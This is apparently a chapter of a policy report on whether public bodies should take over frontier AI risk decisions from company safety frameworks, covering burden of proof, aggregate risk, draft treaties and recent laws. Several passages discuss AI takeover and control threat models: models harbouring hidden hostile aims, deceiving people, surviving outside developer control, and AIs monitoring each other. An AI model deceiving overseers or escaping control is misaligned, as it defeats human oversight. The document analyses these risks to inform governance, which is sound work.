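Safety tests are often inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI safety institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. After an inconclusive test, a model can proceed if an agency has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions on who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, an AI researcher, assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do. They concede that developers cannot meet the ideal standard, which includes understanding how a system reaches its conclusions, so a strict version of their rule would stop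 frontier development. A looser version would accept a broad risk assessment, but someone would have to judge whether it was good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved some way towards this position. For future models, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls. Anthropic acknowledges that developers will disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties governing all relevant developers should probably decide.

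### What established risk management would add

A public body that took over these decisions would also need fuller documents than the companies have written. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, chiefly those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

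The standard for medical devices defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and seldom state how likely harm then becomes or how bad it would be. Aviation uses a numerical limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Without comparable figures, nobody can tell whether a company's top level for biological weapons represents the same risk as its top level for automated research, or add the two risks together.

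Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks rarely explain why a threshold was set at a particular level or how staff combine the results of several tests, and rarely state whether the people responsible have enough resources. They found that most frameworks start with a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards require a process for finding new ones. An agency that adopted the companies' list would be slow to notice a danger missing from it.

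The standards also have weaknesses. They are abstract, and ISO reviews each one only every five years. Company frameworks include useful practices that are rare in general standards, such as quick tests that trigger deeper ones and channels for reporting incidents. Meeting the standards also would not move decisions to a public body, because ISO's general standard for risk management leaves ultimate responsibility with the organisation's top management. A company could satisfy it and still decide for itself how much risk the public should bear.

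### One threshold, rewritten

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the April 2025 version, shows how much an international agency would have to add. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. That is workable when the same company writes the sentence, interprets it and acts on it. An agency would have to settle at least these terms:

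| Term | OpenAI's version | What an international rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | OpenAI | Every developer, public or private, above a stated amount of training computation |
| Forbidden acts | Release without safeguards | Also large-scale internal use and transfer of the weights |
| Version to test | One that almost never refuses, with the best available tools | The same, with a duty to hand it over |
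| Novice | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | A level of education, a budget, a team size and a time limit |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A written list of those tools |
| "Meaningful" help | No figure | A minimum rise in success and a level of statistical confidence |
| Known threats | No list | A list of agents, probably secret |
| "Create" | No list of steps in the threshold | The stages a novice must complete, with harmless substitutes |
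| Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A figure that suits the agency's purpose |
| Likelihood | No figure | A maximum yearly probability with safeguards in place |
| Adequate safeguards | Those that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A pass mark against attackers of stated skill |
| Tester | OpenAI, with outsiders when it sees a need | The agency, or an evaluator it assigns |
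| Burden of proof | Judgement on all the evidence | The developer's, so an unclear result counts as a failure |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership | A panel with a voting rule and limits on conflicts of interest |
| Deadline | None | A number of days, and a default if the agency misses it |
| Rivals' conduct | May justify weaker safeguards | No effect |
| Retesting | After changes that OpenAI considers significant | A list of changes and an expiry date |
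| Secrets | OpenAI may redact its reports | Rules on who sees hazardous findings and trade secrets |
| Appeal | None | A tribunal, and a decision on whether the ban stands meanwhile |
| Breach | Corrective action inside the company | A penalty, and a state with the duty to impose it |
| Amendment | By OpenAI | A body, a majority and a notice period |

With invented figures, the core of the rule might read:

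> No developer may release a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, use it internally on a large scale or transfer its weights without the agency's approval. The agency's tester will give science graduates six months, a fixed budget and an unrestricted copy of the model, and will compare them with graduates who have only the listed tools from 2021. If the model raises the share who complete the listed stages by more than five percentage points, or if the trial cannot exclude such a rise, the developer must show that its safeguards keep the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than *N* people below *P*. If it cannot, the agency will refuse approval, and the state where the developer operates will enforce the refusal.

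The agency could take some of these terms from OpenAI almost unchanged, including the version to test and the 2021 baseline. Others would need negotiation even between companies. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, but for novel weapons it compares a model's help with that of the best AI models of 2023. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it unclear exactly which capability OpenAI's biological threshold describes. The tests are also hard to hand over. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one of OpenAI's newer biology evaluations, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. An agency would need its own supply of unpublished results, because a model may already have learned the published ones.

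Technical expertise cannot settle *N* and *P*, which specify how many deaths the public should risk, and how often, in return for the benefits of AI. An agency concerned only with existential risk would set *N* far above OpenAI's "thousands" and might therefore have to approve models that could cause a massacre below that threshold.

### Why separate limits do not add up to a limit for the world

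Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of ten developers keeps its chance of causing a catastrophe to 1% a year, and that the ten risks are independent. The chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99¹⁰, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though each developer could truthfully report that it had stayed within its limit throughout.

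The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Developers use similar training methods and similar tests, so they may share the same blind spots. At the extreme, any flaw that leads one to catastrophe leads them all there at once, and ten developers are no more dangerous than one. Developers may also share a deeper uncertainty. Suppose there is one chance in ten that current methods are unsafe, in which case each developer has a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each developer's risk in the first year is still 1%, but the total comes out differently:

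| Assumption | Joint risk in one year | Joint risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent across developers and years | 9.6% | 63% |
| All developers fail together, years independent | 1% | 9.6% |
| One chance in ten that the shared methods are unsafe | 6.5% | 10% |

The 63% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The argument against separate limits still holds, because a yearly limit of 1% per developer would not keep the world's risk near 1% over a decade under any of these assumptions. With ten independent developers, each would have to stay below about 0.01% a year to achieve that, and with twenty, below about 0.005%. Somebody has to count the developers and divide the permitted risk among them, and no developer has the authority to do that for its rivals.

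Regulators in other industries often set limits one site at a time. The US nuclear regulator's goal, which Scholefield and colleagues cite as an example of a quantified limit, is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 400 reactors each just met that goal independently, the chance that at least one would suffer core damage would be about 3.9% a year. Countries can accept that risk because a damaged reactor does not end civilisation. Existential risk has to be judged by its total across all sites, because humanity would not recover from even one catastrophe.

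Total risk is harder to control when companies judge only their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose existing models create a yearly risk of 1%, and a developer may release a new one if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. If the first release adds the full 0.1 points, the next developer measures from a baseline of 1.1%. After thirty such releases the risk is 4%, although every developer passed the test honestly.

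OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents part of this drift, because a rival's new model does not change what counts as "High" ability. The company can still weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with poorer ones, although it promises to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its absolute limit, a promise to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic will still report when its models pose a significant absolute risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal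 risk.

A company acting alone may well be right that withdrawing its model achieves nothing if another company's model can give a terrorist the same help. But withdrawing both models would remove the danger. An agency with authority over both developers can compare having both models with having neither, and this is the best reason for moving the decision out of the companies. The same reason counts against stopping at national agencies, because an American agency could excuse a dangerous American model by pointing to a Chinese one, just as companies now point to each other.

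### Whether public bodies could take the decisions over

Opponents reply that governments lack the staff to make these decisions and act too slowly. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and expects a government agency to do the evaluators' work only eventually. Amodei adds that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He warns, from experience with Anthropic's own policy, that a company following a rigid list of requirements can put 95% of its compliance effort into things that hardly matter while missing some of the largest risks.

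Treaties are also hard to revise, which counts against the plan. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The last again revised the threshold for automated research, because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a treaty had contained the February wording, its members might still have been negotiating the first correction by then.

Part of the answer is to put only the limit on risk into the treaty and leave the tests to specialists. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes could revise the computing threshold without a new treaty. Private evaluators could supply some of the staff. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the group's outside tests of a model for biological misuse before the model's release in November. SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported first findings four days later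 and delivered a final report on 13 November. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

Eighteen days is fast enough for a commercial release, so the case is good evidence that testing can move outside the company. It is weaker evidence that decisions can, because OpenAI chose to give SecureBio access and SecureBio had no power to stop the release. The rewritten rule also includes a six-month trial, so an agency would have to rely on quicker substitutes or make developers wait.

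Governments can build on existing work, since Anthropic already submits its models to the US and British institutes before release and has called for well-funded testing teams inside the US standards agency. Until such teams exist, the rule for what happens when an agency runs out of time matters a great deal. OpenAI's blueprint for US law would let the developer go ahead, so a shortage of staff would weaken the protection. The treaty would make the developer wait, which is safer, but the delay would cost the developer money. Every delayed company, and every government that wanted its companies to win, would then have a reason to press for quick approvals.

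Centralizing decisions also creates the risk that one agency's flawed test will miss a danger at every developer, whereas if each company ran its own test, at least one might catch it. A network of institutes running different tests would reduce this risk, but it would need even more of the specialists whom governments already struggle to find.

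## The view that company practice is the wrong starting point

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, researchers and campaigners began arguing about whether governments should build on company frameworks at all. Anthropic had just published the first one, and ARC Evals, which later became METR, was urging other developers to follow. At the time, people called these frameworks "responsible scaling policies", where scaling means building larger models with more computing power.

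Critics have since made three independent arguments against this approach: that the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, that companies will shape the resulting rules to suit themselves, and that a tolerable voluntary scheme will take the place of a binding one.

### Safe until shown dangerous

Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, argued for affirmative evidence of safety in *Taking control* (2023), which he wrote for the summit. He said that under a company framework, developers may treat frontier AI as safe until a tester shows that a model already has a dangerous ability. He contrasted this with US nuclear regulation, which requires an operator to show, before building a power plant, that the plant would raise its neighbours' cancer risk by no more than 0.1%. He thought that where the risk is extinction, proof of danger may come too late.

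A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one in ten models of a new generation is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 2.2% chance (20 in 920) of being dangerous. A developer that stops only on proof of danger will go ahead, but a regulator who wants the chance below 0.1% will refuse until the test catches about 99.1% of dangerous models.

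Miotti doubted that any test could do so well, because testers would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, and people keep finding new abilities in models long after release. He also suggested that a developer might prove safety by making a convincing case that a model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or by showing that getting around its protections would cost more than $100,000, though nobody can yet do either.

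In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who was then working on AI standards in European and international bodies, drew on risk management to argue that an organisation should first state how much risk it will accept and then demonstrate that the actual risk is lower. By that standard, "we don't know" counts as a failure. Anthropic's policy described a model at its third safety level as "unlikely" to survive by itself outside the company's control. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that such a model would cause extinction, and their answers went as high as 5%. This informal poll is poor evidence of the real risk, but Anthropic's policy gave no estimate to compare it with.

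Campos also criticized the escape clause for companies with less careful rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". Every leading developer has some reason to think of itself as the careful one, so the clause could excuse them all.

Although he in effect rejected company policies as a template, he would have kept much of the companies' work, including ARC Evals' threat models, benchmarks and safety margins. He wanted to fit these into an existing risk management standard, where tests of a model's abilities would be used to monitor a risk that someone had already estimated.

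### The replies of 2023

People who had helped to design or promote the policies replied within weeks and conceded a good deal. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the company's policy, distinguished two kinds of test. Testers can find out fairly reliably whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, but they do not yet know how to find out whether it *would* try. In his view, a good policy therefore relies on the first kind of test while models are too weak to take control from people, and leaves an explicit gap for the second. Once a model might be strong enough to take control, its developer must either show that it understands the model well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims or stop scaling.

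On this account, the burden of proof does move to the developer, but only once a model could be dangerous in that way. Hubinger thought that people who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into the policies. Governments would then make the policies compulsory, which he thought would be fairly easy once about 80% of developers had signed up, leaving only a reckless minority.

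Paul Christiano, who was also refining and promoting the idea, thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he accepted that a remaining 1% risk of extinction would hardly be "responsible", and that a lasting global pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chip production would continue, so developers could catch up quickly afterwards, and some work would move to countries with laxer rules.

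Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately. He still supported responsible scaling policies because sceptics could sign them too, a reason he later gave for if-then commitments as well. Once sceptics had accepted that some test results would justify a pause, others could argue with them about which results.

Hubinger's reply works only if someone holds developers accountable for the gap in their policies. A reader who reviewed his post in early 2025 noted that Anthropic had still not set requirements for its next safety level about a year and a half after publishing its policy. The reader also saw no likely way for 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in the time available. METR later found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks, which is fairly close to 80%, but some of those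 conditions may be inadequate.

Miotti seems right that a developer should have to show its model is safe when a mistake could be irreversible. But a legislature could impose that requirement and still start from company practice by keeping the companies' tests, as the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. To reject company practice altogether, a critic also has to believe that nobody will be able to prove advanced models safe for a long time. In that case, better tests would not make it safe to go ahead, and the sensible rule would limit what anyone may build.

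### Who writes the first draft

A responsible scaling policy requires a company to decide which protections a more capable model needs, but not whether anyone should build it. Campos thought that even the name implied, before any tests had been run, that the model should be built. He suggested calling these policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a notice at the top of each saying that it was not a recommendation for public policy.

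Critics of Hassabis's standards body feared in 2026 that certification would entrench the largest companies. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University developed the argument about cost in their reading of Amodei's essay. Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews under its own policy, so a law requiring them of everyone would cost it little extra, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face the full expense. Yao and Guo also thought that a reputation for safety would help Anthropic sell shares to the public. They noted that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, although the danger from such weapons crosses borders, and they took this as an attempt to please the Trump administration.

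The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's detailed proposal would exempt nearly every start-up and university. The point about the weapons ban is stronger, because a draft can leave out a question without raising anyone's costs.

Defenders of the incumbent companies can answer that these companies are asking for governments to have the power to block them. That power can hurt them. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, including for foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. It disputed the grounds for the order, saying that the weakness behind it was narrow and that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including one of OpenAI's.

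A company can sincerely ask for regulation and still gain from it. An incumbent may benefit from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its rivals more. A company's request to be blocked is therefore better evidence of good faith when the company does not also choose the grounds, and Anthropic's preferred options limit those grounds quite closely.

For existential risk, high costs for newcomers may not be bad, since fewer frontier developers can mean fewer chances of catastrophe. It would be much worse if incumbents used their influence to set the threshold just above whatever they planned to build next.

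### Whether a voluntary scheme delays a binding one

Campos also argued that legislators cannot tell an ambitious policy from a weak one without figures for the risk, because the two differ mostly in technical details. He expected companies to promote the weak version and politicians to like it because it appeared to offer safety without sacrificing progress. A commenter on Hubinger's post added that a policy that looks adequate to governments but isn't would be much worse than one that is plainly inadequate. Hubinger said he shared this worry.

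Karnofsky answered that the effect depends on whether the public wants strict rules. If it does, legislators will treat the industry's scheme as a minimum. If it does not, there would be no strict law for the scheme to displace, and an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a gain. This argument leaves out the case in between, where a strict law has barely enough support to pass and a respectable voluntary scheme persuades a few legislators that they can wait. Christiano expected the policies to make regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the opposite.

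Weak laws alone would not show that displacement had happened, because the laws might have been just as weak without the frameworks. Better evidence would be legislators dropping a strict bill and citing the companies' frameworks as the reason, or a law that accepted a published framework as compliance and that nobody later tightened. Comparing countries would be of limited help, since companies may make the most voluntary commitments where they most fear regulation. Laws that started from the frameworks and required more would instead support Christiano's view.

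The events of 2026 do not fully fit either forecast. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft asked for compulsory rules, which they would be unlikely to do if they were relying on voluntary ones to prevent legislation. But OpenAI's blueprint lets developers decide whether to release their models, which is close to the weak version Campos expected companies to promote. The reader who reviewed Hubinger's post in 2025 thought the United States might not pass durable rules soon even if most companies had good policies. If that was right, political resistance explains the lack of binding law at least as well as displacement does.

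### A treaty limit on computing power

Critics who think nobody can yet prove an advanced model safe would forbid developers to train one. Miotti proposed a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training, roughly the amount he thought ChatGPT had needed. Only an international consortium, working in a closed facility, could go above the cap. Developers of the larger models below the cap would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Governments would also hold emergency drills, in which they might have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

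The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the text of a possible treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The limits depend on the computation a developer uses:

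| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only listed techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, as the companies' frameworks try to do. They chose to limit computation instead because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A company that relies on a capability threshold may discover that it has crossed the threshold only after the dangerous model exists.

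Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Someone trying to cheat with 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, and would not need permission for the run. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or more efficient. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no way to avoid it here. They suggest that inspectors could monitor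 the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Members would respond to violations first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful AI and the United States' lead, and creates some openings for authoritarian governments. The cap was also lower than the computation used to train 50 to 100 models that already existed in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are worth accepting because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they would build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency between states.

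### Plan A

A less restrictive blueprint came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its new proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a year-by-year story, but as a recommendation and not a prediction. The main steps are these:

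1. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and everyone pauses new training runs while they negotiate, as *A short summary of AI 2040* explains.
2. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit.
3. Existing companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, start training again. They publish their methods and stay under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time.
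4. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
5. Developers build superintelligence only when that work has succeeded, in 2040 or later.

The plan allows a long but insecure delay. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors could expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the rest might need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Arms control agreements also tend to lapse, so the governments should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. To discourage cheating, each country would put new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, the United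 States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That risk is unacceptable by MIRI's standard and would not meet Miotti's burden of proof. Kokotajlo defends the plan as better than every alternative he knows of, much as Christiano and Karnofsky defended company policies in 2023.

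Other critics objected to the plan's design. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor everyone's chips, but not how they would decide what to do about what they saw. A commenter on the announcement objected to publishing research, because someone might find and spread an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety cases. He added that Plan S, a stricter shutdown that *AI 2040* also sketches, might be even better than Plan A.

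### What these designs keep from the companies

| Company practice | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A computing cap replaces them | Computing limits replace them | Kept, as a ceiling that two governments set |
| Evaluations | Developers submit them as proof of safety, and government inspectors check them | Officials monitor permitted training and can pause it if they see worrying abilities | Kept, with the research open to outsiders |
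| Red-teaming | Could supply evidence of how hard a model is to misuse | Not part of the training rules | Constant, by people and by AIs made to act as if hostile |
| Safety cases | Required between the two computing thresholds | Cannot justify training above the cap | Required, and based on keeping AIs contained |
| The company's power to decide | Ends above the lower threshold | Ends at 10²² FLOP | Survives below the ceiling |

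Plan A keeps nearly all the companies' methods, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues would also have AIs from other companies and countries monitor each company's AIs. MIRI's draft keeps the fewest, but officials would still use tests of the permitted models to help decide when to change the computing limits.

Each design also eventually needs a kind of test that the companies do not have. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the ban after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed on which methods work. Miotti's consortium would need compelling evidence of safety before it built anything more powerful, and the governments in Plan A would need it before they let anyone go beyond expert level. Each design would therefore need a way to tell whether a very capable model would act against people if it could, which is the test Hubinger left as a gap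 in 2023.

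## How much company practice has already passed into law and international agreements

Governments began adopting parts of the companies' frameworks while critics were still debating whether they should. Between May 2024 and December 2026, versions of company practice appeared in two voluntary international schemes, a European code backed by law, three American state laws, a presidential order and a White House accord. Each time, the drafters kept only some of the companies' practices and added others.

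### Seoul and the G7

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out what each framework should contain. A company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them. It would also red-team its models and protect their weights.

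All this and the strongest promise came from frameworks that a few companies already had. Under that promise, a company would not, "in the extreme", develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

Governments added a modest role for themselves. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share details too sensitive to publish with those actors. But each company chose its thresholds, judged whether a model had crossed them and decided what to do next. It could change its approach if it published its reasons. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and no international body had the job of checking the frameworks.

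The G7 countries had separately agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code, which was updated in May 2026. Participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Both the common questions and a permanent international body to collect the answers were new. But the framework only covers reporting, so a company could answer every question truthfully without having a capability threshold or any plan to halt.

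### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in giving company practice legal force. Its AI Act, to which member states gave final approval on the same day as the Seoul announcement, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

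The Act left the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, governments and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI's June blueprint listed the code as one of the ways American companies had already coordinated internationally. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

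That chapter keeps most of what a company framework contains. A signatory defines its own levels of risk, decides in advance which it will accept, tests its models and matches safeguards to the results. It also promises, as in Seoul, not to go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. The drafters added four dangers that every signatory must consider: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also required independent evaluators in most cases, and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

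A signatory still sets its own thresholds, but the Commission can challenge the result. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them. Two months earlier, it was still relying on consent. It confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

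Regulators may also have influenced the companies. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code listed it as a danger that signatories must assess. The timing alone does not prove that the code was the reason.

### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the states acted first. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. According to Lehane, California established the core disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent checks.

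California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

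SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break the promises in its published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one.

An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report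 an incident within 72 hours, rather than the fifteen days California allows.

The two episodes suggest that a ban on dangerous releases is much harder to enact than a duty to disclose. The evidence from California is less clear, because Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of their use.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is modelled largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the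 law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying who may carry out an audit, what it must cover and how auditors should protect confidential information, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. They also specified that private citizens cannot sue under the law. The clearer rules on auditors probably make the law stronger, but without private lawsuits, enforcement depends on one official's willingness to act.

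Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate nationwide. However, only California's law was in force in December 2026. In Illinois, whistleblower protection and some disclosure duties begin in January 2027, and the requirements for a safety framework and an audit begin in January 2028.

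Congress could also override all the state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law that builds on the state rules and then overrides any that deal with the same risks. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who examined OpenAI's blueprint closely, warned that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests and standards, the country would have neither system. She also pointed out that the voluntary commitments, the European code, the state laws and CAISI's work share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so somebody would first have to reconcile them.

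### The presidential order and the power behind it

The federal government was mainly interested in testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with developers in May 2026 that allowed it to evaluate models before their public release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that went further (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

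Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

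The order uses the companies' method of a capability threshold, an evaluation and a staged release. The important change is that a public official sets the threshold, which neither the European code nor the state laws provide for. But the threshold covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help to make a biological weapon or escape human control would not reach it on those grounds. The threshold is also classified, so the public cannot read it and another government could hardly copy it.

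The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the same section nevertheless provides a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory system would need most. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have gone further without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

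Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing power to impose the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the administration approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, concluded that the programme was voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as establishing an involuntary licensing system.

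Company practice and government power played separate roles in this episode. The Center for American Progress says the government's process began after Anthropic announced in April how good Mythos was at hacking. The power to stop a release came from export law, which is not based on any company's safety framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration settled the details of its voluntary framework with the leading developers but kept them private, which annoyed smaller developers.

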